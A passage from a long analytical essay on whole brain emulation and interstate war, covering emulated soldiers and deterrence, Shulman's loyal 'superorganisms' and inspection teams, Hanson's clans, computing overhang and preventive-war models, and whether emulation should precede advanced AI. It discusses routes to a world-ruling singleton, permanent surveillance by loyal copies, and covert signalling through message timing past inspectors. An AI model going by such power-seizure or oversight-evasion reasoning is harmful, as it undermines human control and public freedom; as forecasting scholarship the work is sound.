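The rival might be equally indifferent to casualties, which would make it harder to intimidate and its threat to retaliate more credible. A human submarine crew whose country had already been destroyed might see no point in killing millions of strangers, but copies selected for obedience would probably carry out their orders. The more credible threat would help keep the peace if retaliation could destroy something the attacker valued. If retaliation could destroy only easily replaced copies, both sides would have less reason for restraint.

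### What casualties and drones suggest

The political scientist John Mueller, in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold. If voters regarded an emulated soldier restored from a saved state as unharmed, losses in battle would reduce support for a war much less.

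But voters respond to more than the number of deaths. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler argued in *Paying the Human Costs of War* (2009) that Americans will tolerate considerable casualties if they expect to win. Valentino, Huth and Croco found in *Bear Any Burden?* (2010) that highly democratic states suffered fewer military and civilian deaths in interstate wars. This fits the idea that elected leaders try to avoid casualties, but it doesn't show that they start fewer wars.

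Drones are a closer comparison, because they let a government use force without risking a crew. The experiments in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke 2018) suggest that drones affect Americans' support for military action, though not in a simple way. In *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022), national security professionals played through crises in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and they escalated less when it was a drone. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate.

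By analogy with drones, restorable soldiers might make governments more willing to start small operations and less inclined to avenge their losses. The analogy fails if people think of the soldier as a person and the restored copy as somebody else. It is also of little help with Shulman's example, because a drone protects its crew but not the people at home whom retaliation would kill.

The longer historical record gives weak support to the idea that valuing life discourages war. *The puzzle of war*, an explainer built on Fearon's model, lists a higher valuation of life among the trends that have made large wars between states rarer. By one estimate posted with it, annual conflict deaths as a share of world population fell by nearly half per century from 1400 to 2000, but this trend explains only about 8 per cent of the variation.

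Rulers' attitudes may matter more than soldiers'. Mann (2023) concludes in *Wars, Rulers, Rationality*, a study of wars across many centuries, that a handful of rulers and their advisers have almost always made the initial decision for war or peace. A human ruler with an army of replaceable copies could gain from a war while suffering little from it, but in a true superorganism the leader would share the soldiers' aims and count as replaceable too.

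### Hanson's doubts about superorganisms

Replying to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson agrees that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that it requires much sharing of values. Successful organisations have enforced loyalty mostly on small scales, more in teams and firms than in nations. If the benefits of sharing more values outweighed the drawbacks, he would expect groups somewhat larger than today's, not a single group that ruled the world.

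He also thinks uniformity would slow innovation. If one copy spends a year tracking submarines and another spends it organising supplies, there may be no way to merge the two minds afterwards. The superorganism could keep both and risk their values drifting apart, or keep a generalist who was worse at each job. Selecting for extra loyalty could also reduce other abilities, perhaps mental agility, because evolution has already shaped humans to work in loyal teams.

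Hanson expects property, contracts and trade to provide most of the same gains more easily. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Copies would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft or enslavement by other lineages, so applying the same rules within a lineage would take little extra effort. Hanson had already suggested in his 2008 post *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap* that the owner who switches off an obsolete worker could be another copy of the same mind.

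Contracts are less useful on a battlefield. Courts can evict a copy that stops paying, and armies can punish deserters, but punishment means little to a soldier who will be deleted that evening whatever happens. To fight willingly, it would have to care about something that outlasted it, such as its lineage, comrades or cause.

Hanson concedes that workers in one range of jobs might all be copies of a single, intensely trained emulation, and that they would find it easier to agree on values. An army might well be made up of such copies. His objections are stronger against a superorganism that includes a whole society, which the 90 per cent example requires. Generals, engineers and bankers who had adapted to different work might not all regard the loss of nine-tenths of the population as routine.

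### War among clans

In Hanson's own forecast, emulations also worry little about deletion, but for a different reason. In *The Age of Em*, they see the end of a copy that has finished a short task as losing something they chose not to remember, rather than as death. They "need not fear death", he writes, but would still fear the destruction that war brings.

He expects most wages to go to about 1,000 clans, each made up of all the copies of one person. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes the clans as competing groups, possibly with billions or trillions of members. Emulations would trust their clans more than people trust their families. Each clan would negotiate over labour and take part in politics as a unit, and would try to stop its members from arguing or competing with one another.

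Hanson's forecast for war is mixed. Poverty makes war more likely, and most emulations would earn near-subsistence wages. But most would also have a subjective age of 50 or more, and he expects older minds to prefer peace to excitement. They would live in a few big city-states, which suggests fewer small wars and more big ones. The drone research suggests instead that states would use small-scale force more readily, but it concerns what states lose by using soldiers rather than how big the states are.

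Clan loyalty might not determine who fought whom. Hanson's *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) predicts that emulations will identify less with their individual personalities and more with particular teams. Teams would include members of different clans, and the most productive clans would probably work in every city. A war between two cities could put copies of the same person on both sides. Their clan would have a reason to oppose the war and might be well placed to negotiate. But people have often fought their relatives in civil wars.

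### Inspectors who forget

The qualities that make copies useful soldiers could also make them good inspectors. In Shulman's joint inspection teams, copies from both sides would examine the same sensory feeds and each could raise the alarm alone, so one side couldn't silence the team by corrupting its own members. The inspectors would also have to accept regular resets and the resulting memory loss.

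The teams' short, public messages would limit leaks. If a team could send only one of 16 agreed messages after each visit, each message could carry at most 4 bits of information. A one-megabyte defence plan contains about 8 million bits, so leaking it would take around 2 million visits. A dishonest member might also signal through the timing of messages, so the schedule would have to be fixed in advance.

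*The Age of Em* describes a simpler version. Two people who disagree each put a copy of themselves in a sealed "safe", where one copy shows the other the secret evidence. The safe releases only one bit of information, such as whether the second copy now agrees. A government could use this to convince a rival that it had no weapons programme, without revealing what its computers were doing instead.

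Such evidence could avert preventive wars caused by secrecy. In the earlier example, a declining state attacked if it thought there was more than a 40 per cent chance that its rival was secretly building emulations. Suppose it initially puts the chance at 50 per cent. If inspectors would detect nine in ten secret programmes and never raise false alarms, an inspection that found nothing would lower the state's estimate to about 9 per cent, and it would no longer attack.

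However, a team that remembers nothing from its last visit can't notice that a stock of computers has doubled unless it has a record of the old figure. The two sides would have to agree on which figures to keep. A single hostile member could also raise a false alarm as an excuse for war, so a second team might have to check each alarm.

Verification alone doesn't solve the commitment problem, because a country could openly break the treaty once it was strong enough. Shulman therefore has joint teams help enforce the treaty too. If both sides' police and armed forces contained copies from both lineages, neither government could easily use those forces to break the treaty. Shulman suggests that enough such arrangements could unite many superorganisms into a singleton with the final say worldwide.

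### Permanent tyranny

A government with tested, unchanging emulations as police could enforce a ban on dangerous weapons or a liberal democratic constitution. It could also create what Shulman calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He notes that there might be as many loyal copies as other residents. At $10 an hour for each copy, assigning one to watch each of 60 million people around the clock would cost about $5 trillion a year. If the price of running an emulation fell to ten cents an hour, the total would be about $53 billion a year, which a rich dictatorship could afford.

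Past dictators also had to worry about ambitious subordinates. A dictator who relied on copies of one loyal officer, and replaced each copy before it could change its mind, would largely avoid that danger. Civil war might become almost impossible under such a regime. But opponents who foresaw this would have a reason to revolt before the copies were in place, especially if they expected to lose their freedom permanently.

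Hanson and Shulman disagreed about this danger in 2008, in the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky later published. Shulman asked how likely a secret government project run on Stalinist lines, with a six-month lead and methods for controlling emulations, would be to establish a singleton. Hanson answered that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check work histories, and that neither comes close to producing a totalitarian world.

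Hanson's examples are much weaker tools than an army of identical copies whose loyalties their owner has tested and can reset. But Shulman had not yet explained how a project with such an army would overcome every other armed state, and said the explanation would take several more posts.

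## Which part of the technology is finished last

A secret project would be most dangerous if it could run a very large number of copies within days of its first successful emulation. It could do that only if a great deal of suitable hardware already existed, which depends on the order in which researchers develop the three things emulation needs: computers fast enough to run a brain, scanners good enough to record one, and a model of brain cells that can turn the recording into a working program.

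Hanson compared the orders in which the parts of the technology could be finished in *Bad Emulation Advance* (2009), a blog post about an IBM simulation with more neurons than a cat's brain. DARPA, the American defence research agency, was spending at least $40 million on brain-like chips. Hanson called this "exactly the wrong research" because he thought emulation would be safest if computing were finished last, and better chips made that less likely.

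Nobody knows which part of the technology will be finished last. In Sandberg's simulated scenarios, computing was last in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. With a different set of historical data on computing power, neuroscience was last in 51 per cent and computing in 32 per cent.

### If computing is last

Researchers would know how to emulate a human before they could afford to. They could emulate smaller animals first, so governments would have plenty of warning. A human brain is about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's. If the computing an emulation needs rises in proportion to brain size, and the price of computing halves every two years, a project with a fixed budget could emulate a human about 22 years after its first mouse. A project that multiplied its budget by 100 would still wait about nine years.

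A project could emulate a human sooner by accepting a slow emulation. At a hundredth of human speed, an emulation would take almost two years to do a week's thinking. It would be useless in a crisis, but it would show every government that the method worked.

Hanson expects the first emulations in this case to be expensive, and to take over jobs slowly as their price falls. A country's emulated workforce could grow only as fast as its stock of computers, so a rival would lose little by starting a few months late. He also expects access to be fairly equal, because the computer industry is large and has many competing producers. There is less competition in the most advanced AI chips, most of which are made by TSMC in Taiwan. If computing were the only limit on the number of emulations, control of TSMC's factories would be worth much more, and Taiwan's status is already in dispute.

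### If neuroscience is last

If neuroscience were finished last, computers would keep improving while neuroscientists were stuck. This would create a computing overhang, meaning there would already be enough hardware to run many emulations as soon as the science was ready. Salamon (2011) made the same point about artificial intelligence. If software is what holds AI back, there may be enough hardware by the time the software works for it to think far faster than humans do.

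Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from a common argument that cheap, human-level processing power would lead to human-level AI within about two decades. Critics reply that having good hardware doesn't mean anyone knows how to write the program. Sandberg took this reply seriously in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his summary of the argument. He noted that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Some research also seems to take time however many people do it, and Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 working for ten.

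People who think hardware is the main obstacle should therefore expect the first human-level AI to use nearly all the computing its makers can afford, leaving little for copies, while those who think software is the main obstacle should expect it to arrive later, with a lot of hardware to spare. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth. He added that emulation would be dangerous in the same way if neuroscience were the main obstacle.

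Neuroscience may depend less on sudden insight than this comparison suggests. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, one way to learn how neurons change over time is to grow them in dishes, stimulate them and examine the results. A richer project could run more of these experiments at once, so progress might be fairly steady.

Steady research could still produce a sudden result. An emulation whose cells are slightly wrong might behave like someone drunk or insane, and no army would put it in command. A final improvement could turn it from a useless program into one worth copying 10 million times. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 27*, another part of the online guide to Bostrom's book, also suggests that emulation may be unusually prone to abrupt progress, because researchers would be copying a design that already works and a partial copy may be useless.

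### If scanning is last

An overhang would also occur if the computers and cell models were ready before anyone could scan a whole human brain. Scanning is mostly engineering, so its progress should be easier to predict than progress in neuroscience. But Hanson notes that the scanning industry is small and that a surprise investment could speed it up. The first team to succeed would decide whose mind ran on the available computers, and it might gain a lot of power unless it had already made deals with the other teams.

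After the first person is emulated, scanning more people would be slow. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, with components costing $1–2 billion. A project with that many microscopes could add one person a year, while copies of the first person could multiply within hours and, as Hanson warns, take most of the jobs.

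The character of the first few people scanned would then matter a great deal. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) expects them to be more ethical than average. The public would probably debate the choice a lot, and he thinks more people would want to upload someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical. He accepts that unethical people might be able to get themselves uploaded, and that market forces might later favour profitable workers over ethical ones.

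A secret military project would avoid the public debate and probably choose people for their loyalty. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, writes that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or to humanity. But loyalty to one government would not reassure its rivals, and Washington would be more alarmed by a million copies of a devoted Chinese officer than by a million copies of a corrupt one.

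### Hardware for 100 emulations or for 10 million

Suppose a country runs its first useful emulation when it has enough hardware for 100 emulations. It gains the equivalent of a small company. If its hardware then grew about 2.4-fold a year, the forecast growth rate of the world's stock of AI chips from 2025 to 2027, it would need about 13 years to reach 10 million emulations. If it instead had hardware for 10 million from the start, and each copy could make another in an hour, it would reach 10 million in about a day, because 24 doublings turn one emulation into more than 10 million.

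This difference could determine whether a rival attacks. Suppose the stronger of two countries has 8 million skilled workers and the weaker has 2 million. Each emulation counts as one worker, and each country's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two countries' combined workers. The stronger country's chance is 0.8 today. In the two-period model of preventive war, no offer can keep the peace if 2*p1* − *p2* is greater than 1, where *p1* is the stronger country's present chance of winning and *p2* is its future chance.

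| What changes | Stronger country's future chance of winning | 2 × *p1* − *p2* | Can an offer keep the peace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker country gains 100 emulations | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Weaker country gains 10 million | 0.4 | 1.2 | No |
| Both countries gain 10 million | 0.6 | 1.0 | Only just |

As the last row shows, an overhang can also help the country that is behind. If both countries have idle computers, the stronger one can recover half of the ground it lost with only the code and a scan, which it might steal or receive in a deal. If computing is finished last, stolen code is much less useful, because the thief would still have to get the computers. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom argues that abundant hardware also gives small projects a better chance of competing, and he expects them to be less careful about safety.

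To start a preventive war, the stronger country would also have to see the shift coming. It might not if neuroscience were last. Sandberg warns that a breakthrough could come while society thinks the field has been stuck for years, so the balance of power might change before anyone considered a war. A scanning plant with 16,000 microscopes and more than a thousand staff would be easier to notice and to bomb. Hanson seems to consider neuroscience the worst piece to have last, but under the model, having scanning last could carry a higher risk of preventive war, because there would be both a large overhang and a visible target. However, the threat of an attack might stop anyone from building the plant, as with other visible programmes.

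### Whether sooner is safer

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would generally be safer if it happened sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also think it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since this would increase the initial population of emulations, but they consider this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario.

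A larger initial population would presumably make it harder for one person's copies, or one government's, to dominate. If laboratories in 50 countries had already scanned 1,000 people, a working cell model could make it possible to emulate all of them within months. But if the computers were also ready, neuroscience would be finished last, which would bring the unpredictability that Hanson feared. The two recommendations are most compatible if computing is finished after both scanning and neuroscience. If computers are already plentiful, the choice is between a sudden success involving many different people and a more predictable one involving very few.

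Hurrying would reduce the overhang only if it sped up the right research. If neuroscience is finished last, speeding it up would leave fewer computers idle when emulation first succeeds, while speeding up chip development would leave more. If computing is finished last, faster neuroscience wouldn't bring the first human emulation forward, but it could bring animal emulations sooner and so give a longer warning.

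An early date doesn't guarantee that hardware will be scarce. In Sandberg's scenarios, emulation tended to arrive earlier when scanning or neuroscience was finished last than when computing was, partly because he assumed that serious scanning research would begin within 30 years. The argument for haste assumes that emulating a given brain takes a fixed amount of computing, so the sooner someone learns to do it, the fewer computers will be available to run it.

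Delay adds more to the overhang if computing keeps getting cheaper. In an early version of Sandberg's model, prices approached a permanent floor by about 2040, after which further delay would add little. In *Computing cost floor soon*, Hanson objects that progress may slow but doubts that costs will soon stop falling permanently. If he is right, much more spare hardware would be available for a breakthrough in 2080 than for one in 2050.

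Bostrom sees one possible advantage in an overhang. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he thinks a faster transition is more likely than a slower one to produce a singleton rather than several competing powers. A singleton would have no rival state to fight, but a state trying to become one would first have to overcome the others. Bostrom still thinks faster hardware progress is bad on balance.

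### Whether waiting would give institutions time to prepare

One objection to hurrying is that governments could use the extra years to agree on rules. 80,000 Hours argues that emulation should be more predictable than other forms of AI, because researchers will very probably emulate simple organisms such as roundworms before humans, giving society some time to adapt.

That warning could be short if the overhang were large. If someone emulated a mouse when there was already enough idle hardware to emulate 10 million humans, the remaining delay would be the time needed to scan a human brain and test the result, rather than the 22 years needed for computers to become cheap enough.

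In 2010, Sandberg considered what preparing for a late breakthrough would involve. Researchers would have to recognise the risk, and governments would need ways to limit arms races and the spread of the technology. They might even slow Moore's law, the exponential growth in computing power. He thought this would be very hard, because most people wouldn't expect the breakthrough and so would have little reason to maintain expensive protections against it.

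The history of nuclear weapons supports his doubts. Governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic explosion, when they had seen what the weapons could do and had been through several frightening crises. If emulation arrived gradually, governments would gain similar experience while there were still few emulations. Another 20 years in which the technology remained hypothetical might produce little except discussion. Delay would probably be more useful after a convincing demonstration, such as an emulated monkey, because governments would then have a reason to act.

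Delay would also make the problem harder. A ten-year wait would make the overhang 32 times larger if available computing doubles every two years, and more than 5,000 times larger if it grows 2.4-fold a year. Any agreement reached in those ten years would have to survive a much more sudden shift in power.

### Whether the benefit of arriving early has gone

Computers have improved enormously since Eckersley and Sandberg wrote their article in 2013. The simulation that Hanson discussed in 2009 had 1 billion neurons and ran at 1/100 of natural speed. In 2024 researchers simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, at about 1/120 of natural speed. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that supercomputers can now simulate simplified brains on a mammalian scale. None of these simulations reproduces a particular person's mind, but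 they suggest that computing may no longer be the last part of the technology to be finished.

However, simplified neurons may leave out too much. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that a viable emulation must also model certain cells other than neurons and the systems that modulate the brain's activity. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* uses a more detailed model of neurons for its central estimate of 20,000 advanced AI chips per emulation. Emulations using that model could run at no more than about five times human speed. The paper cites a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million such chips at the end of 2026. All of these chips together could run 2,000 emulations, or 20 if governments and companies set aside 1 per cent of them for the purpose.

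On these figures, a breakthrough today would be much closer to the case with hardware for 100 emulations than to the one with hardware for 10 million, so arriving early would still bring most of its benefit. But the same memo mentions an estimate that matching the brain's abilities might take only about a thousandth as much computing as simulating its biology. If researchers could compress an emulation that far without losing the person, the chips that could run 2,000 emulations could run 2 million, and the overhang would already be large.

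Even if each emulation needs 20,000 chips, the benefit may not last. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.4-fold a year, it could support 10 million emulations in about ten years. In Sandberg's model, emulation has only a 2.4 per cent chance of arriving before 2040. If both forecasts are roughly right, hurrying could still reduce the overhang, but it is probably too late for the gradual start that Eckersley and Sandberg hoped for. Most of those chips would be in use for other work when the first emulation ran, but a government preparing for war could requisition them.

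## Emulation before or after advanced AI

Hanson's founding essay, *If Uploads Come First*, assumes that emulations will be the first machines that can do most human work, and most later writers on emulation and war have kept that assumption. Under it, the first country to run emulations would gain workers and soldiers that no rival could match, but it might gain very little if AI already did that work.

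The assumption seemed reasonable while AI was making slow progress. Emulation appeared to need better computers, microscopes and cell models, whereas nobody knew what AI was missing. Even so, Salamon didn't expect a world of emulations to last. Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, argued that if human researchers could design artificial general intelligence, emulated researchers could design it faster. Emulation would therefore lead either to AI or to a lasting halt in research.

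### How far emulation has got

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer well but would probably make up a childhood memory if asked about one that isn't in the diary. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

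Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on whole brain emulation, and the field is still working on very small animals. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several worms and fruit flies. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The largest pieces of mouse and human brain mapped in comparable detail are about a cubic millimetre each. The human piece contains roughly 16,000 neurons, and people fully checked 104 of them.

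Recording what neurons do is harder than mapping them. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once in enough detail to tell them apart. The best attempts cover about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons. Without such recordings, modellers have to guess how strongly each cell responds to its inputs, because a wiring diagram alone isn't enough to work that out.

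The biggest advances of 2026 were in flies. In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026). Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as a seamless map of a single fly's brain and nerve cord. The nerve cord contains much of the circuitry that moves the legs and wings.

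In March, the company Eon Systems had released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that simulated tastes and dust activate sensory neurons in a model of about 140,000 brain cells. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands to the body and passes it to separate software that can already make the body walk like a fly's. Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. The company acknowledges that the model largely lacks learning, hormones and changes in internal state, and that its engineers chose many of the links between brain and body by hand.

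Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and other scientists objected. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the virtual body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the model isn't a full copy of a fly.

*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) illustrates the criticism with an experiment. Tuthill and his colleagues connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body, then trained an artificial neural network to translate the model's signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. Realistic behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a model works like the brain it is based on.

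Work on mammals is much further behind, and no one has mapped a whole mouse brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data collected over five years, and doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. A model trained to match recordings would probably be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense. The 2024 run with 86 billion simplified neurons was also a simulation in that sense. Its makers extrapolated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron far fewer connections than a real one has.

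Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, wrote in an essay for Asimov Press that he expects an accurate emulation of an insect-sized brain within three to eight years. If that works, his optimistic forecast is a mouse brain emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He thinks the human emulation could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute also expects human emulation to be a few decades away. The earliest of the other forecasts is for the mid-2040s, and many of them are for running an emulated brain for only a few seconds.

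Advanced AI could shorten the wait for whole brain emulation by doing the analysis and planning the experiments, but it couldn't make tissue grow or absorb chemicals much faster. Researchers would still have to grow batches of neurons for experiments, test the method on mice, and prepare and scan a human brain. According to one 2026 estimate, this would probably take over a year, or about six months if almost everything worked the first time. Emulation might then arrive long before the 2040s, but only after AI had changed the balance of power.

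### How far the cost must fall

One emulation would need an estimated 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalent chips, mostly to hold the state of trillions of synapses in memory. Running it would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior professional.

More chips wouldn't make the emulation much faster. The model advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds for each step, but the calculations alone take about 11. The practical limit is around five times human speed.

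| Cost per hour | Fall needed to match a $200 wage at human speed | Fall needed at five times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 100-fold | 20-fold |
| $40,000 | 200-fold | 40-fold |
| $80,000 | 400-fold | 80-fold |

If the price of computing halves every two years, a 200-fold fall takes about 15 years and a 40-fold fall about 11. By 2048, near the date in Schons's optimistic forecast, the $40,000 emulation would cost about $20 an hour. Today's high prices are therefore a weak objection to Hanson's forecast of falling wages, because computers could be cheap enough by the time anyone knows how to emulate a person.

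Competition from AI is a much stronger objection. At 2026 prices, a leading AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. An emulation that took three hours to write it would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much. Cheaper chips would lower both prices, so they wouldn't close the gap. Researchers might make emulations far more efficient by compressing them, but AI developers can also make their models more efficient, without having to preserve a particular person.

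### Arguments that pass to AI

If advanced AI came first, wages could collapse without any emulations. If AI did a contract lawyer's work for $1 an hour, human lawyers would lose their income, and an emulated lawyer whose computer cost $10 an hour to run couldn't find clients either. Citizens would still have the same reason to revolt before their government stopped needing them. But Hanson's enormous population of emulations living near subsistence would probably never exist, because no employer would have a reason to create it.

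Humans displaced by AI would also have grievances, but most people may not regard machines as a rival group, so they might direct their anger mainly at the machines' owners. Shulman's problem of the obsolete Alices would arise for AI only if the outdated systems had goals that required them to keep running.

Data centres would be worth seizing for the AI they could run. An invader with 20,000 captured chips could run either one emulated officer or between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading 2026 AI model, and would be unlikely to choose the officer. The case for securing processor time is just as strong for AI as for emulations, because most of Eckersley and Sandberg's argument about theft doesn't depend on what kind of mind the thief wants to run.

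In the two-period model of preventive war, only the size and speed of the shift in power matter. Much of the 2025 writing about war over advanced AI uses similar reasoning, which would apply to emulation only if emulation caused another large shift. A country that already had the equivalent of 10 million AI workers would barely become stronger by adding 100 emulated ones. There would then be little military reason to race for the first emulation or to bomb a rival's scanning laboratory. A computing overhang would also matter less, since the hardware would already be running AI.

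AI would also be the main source of crises that move too fast for human leaders. Emulated planners running at five times human speed would have 50 minutes to think during a ten-minute telephone call, compared with about a week at a thousand times human speed. An emulated president might think faster than a human one but still couldn't keep up with AI systems.

Superorganisms might be easier to build from AI. Shulman's argument depends on finding people whose copies would accept deletion, whereas an AI system may never have feared it. Salamon listed easier coordination among copies as a reason to expect rapid change from AI as well. But a superorganism of AI systems could not make its country's human citizens replaceable. A government would still lose them to nuclear retaliation, so the argument that backups weaken deterrence applies only where much of the population consists of emulated people.

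Shulman's joint inspection teams might still use emulations, because they would need only a few. At $40,000 an hour each, ten emulations working around the clock would cost about $9.6 million a day, which two nuclear powers could afford for a short inspection. They might pay if each trusted a copy of its own citizen more than it trusted an AI. But developers can study and test an AI system much more thoroughly than anyone has studied a human brain, so emulations wouldn't necessarily be more trustworthy.

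### Claims that only a copied person could make

Unlike an AI system, an emulation of a particular person could claim back the house, marriage and public office it remembered having. Since scanning would destroy the original brain, the law might treat the person as dead and pass the house to the children. If courts recognised the emulation as the same person, the children would get nothing. Courts could usually settle such disputes, and the parties could split the value of the house.

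Disputes over political office would be more dangerous. Suppose a dying president has his brain scanned, and his emulation then orders the army to keep obeying him. The vice-president says the president is dead and she is now in charge. Each has armed supporters. They might agree to share power, but whoever gained control of the army could break the agreement. Two copies of the president could make the dispute worse, since each would have the same claim to the office.

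The *digital sphinx* suggests why it would be hard to settle who was right. A convincing manner wouldn't prove that the software reproduced the president's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard tests for emulations. The president's allies might present an AI trained on his speeches and diaries as the man himself, and his opponents might reject a true emulation as a fake. Even a good emulation with slightly wrong learning rules could gradually change in temperament, as people can on long-term medication, which would give both sides evidence.

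Russia had a dispute of this kind in the early 1600s. Ivan the Terrible's son Dmitry had died in 1591, but a man who claimed to be Dmitry invaded with Polish support and took the throne in 1605. After opponents killed him the next year, another man claimed to be the same Dmitry and attracted an army. The country was already in crisis, so the impostors were only part of the cause of the fighting. But the case shows that rivals and foreign powers can exploit a claim to be a dead ruler, even when many people doubt it.

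Neither cheap AI nor expensive emulation would stop a dictator from using emulation to rule indefinitely. Running one emulation continuously at $40,000 an hour would cost about $350 million a year, which is far too much for a lawyer but which a dictator could pay from a national budget. At that price, emulated people would mostly be rulers and billionaires. They would be more like an immortal upper class than the abused caste that Bostrom and Shulman fear, and resentment might come mainly from the humans below them.

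Rights would become a larger question as falling prices let ordinary people afford emulation. An emulated grandmother, unlike an AI system, would have human relatives who could vote and campaign for her. But giving her a vote would bring back the problem of manufactured voters. Running 201 extra copies for an hour on polling day would cost about $8 million at $40,000 an hour each, but only $2,010 at $10 an hour each. AI systems would raise the same problem only if a country let them vote.

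Emulated people would also be worth stealing for what they knew. An intelligence agency could question a stolen copy of a general, restore the copy to its earlier state and try another approach, and it could easily justify paying $40,000 an hour to do so. Stealing emulations could therefore cause a crisis between states long after their labour had stopped being worth stealing.

Most of these claims depend on emulating a specific person. Schons predicted in Asimov Press that the first emulations would be generic, because researchers would have to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation might have a claim to humane treatment, but it would have no former property or political office to reclaim. Disputes over property and office might therefore begin years after the first human emulation.

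### Whether emulation first would be safer

Salamon and Shulman thought developing emulation before AI would probably improve humanity's chances. They worried that countries or companies racing to build AI would neglect safety to save time. Emulations would behave roughly like people, so governments could prepare rules and institutions for them in advance. Testing emulations carefully, restarting them and assigning them to narrow roles could also make groups of them more predictable than groups of humans.

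The case for developing emulation first relied heavily on speed. If a country had a four-year lead in emulation, like the American lead with the atomic bomb, and could run its emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work out how to build AI safely. At five times human speed they would have 20, which might still help but is a much smaller advantage. Experiments on physical machines would take as long as before.

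A rival couldn't know that the leading country would spend the 4,000 years on safety, and might reasonably expect it to develop new weapons instead. A lead that removes the pressure to hurry could therefore be large enough to provoke a preventive war. Salamon and Shulman's argument works best if the rival doesn't notice the lead, or if the leader finds a way to share its gains before the balance of power shifts.

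Bostrom's main reply, in *Superintelligence*, is that developing emulation first could mean two dangerous transitions, first to emulation and then to AI. Suppose going straight to AI carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. Developing emulation first might reduce the risk from AI to 15 per cent but add a 10 per cent risk of its own. The chance of surviving both transitions would be 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent, so the total risk would rise to 23.5 per cent. In this example, developing emulation first would lower the total risk only if it cut the risk from AI to below about 11 per cent.

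The same reasoning applies to war. Each transition could shift power suddenly, giving someone a new reason to attack before the shift happened. But the two risks might not be independent. If emulation let one country dominate the world, no rival would be left to fight over AI. If it gave several countries similar power and joint inspection teams, they might handle the second transition better than the first.

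If AI comes first, emulation might not add a second transition of the same size. Safe and very capable AI would help people manage emulation, and if people had lost control of AI, they would have worse problems than emulation. Bostrom's argument is strongest when the two technologies would otherwise arrive close together, because a modest effort could then change their order. The forecasts are decades apart, so putting emulation first would take an enormous effort or a long enough international halt to AI development.

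Other researchers doubted that emulation would help humans keep up with AI even if it arrived in time. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop at which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, compared the idea to helping horses compete with cars. He also suggested that people might gain an advantage by removing some of an emulation's humanity. Countries under pressure to compete might then end up with minds no longer human enough to provide the safety that Salamon and Shulman hoped for.

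### Whether emulation research does harm

Some critics now argue that research on emulation is harmful unless it succeeds completely, because the benefits would come only at the end, after the danger had grown. Researchers can't jump from today's worm and fly models straight to a human. Along the way they would learn how particular kinds of neuron work or how the brain changes as it learns, and AI developers could use those discoveries without copying a whole person. A partial emulation might supply some of the brain's abilities without its values.

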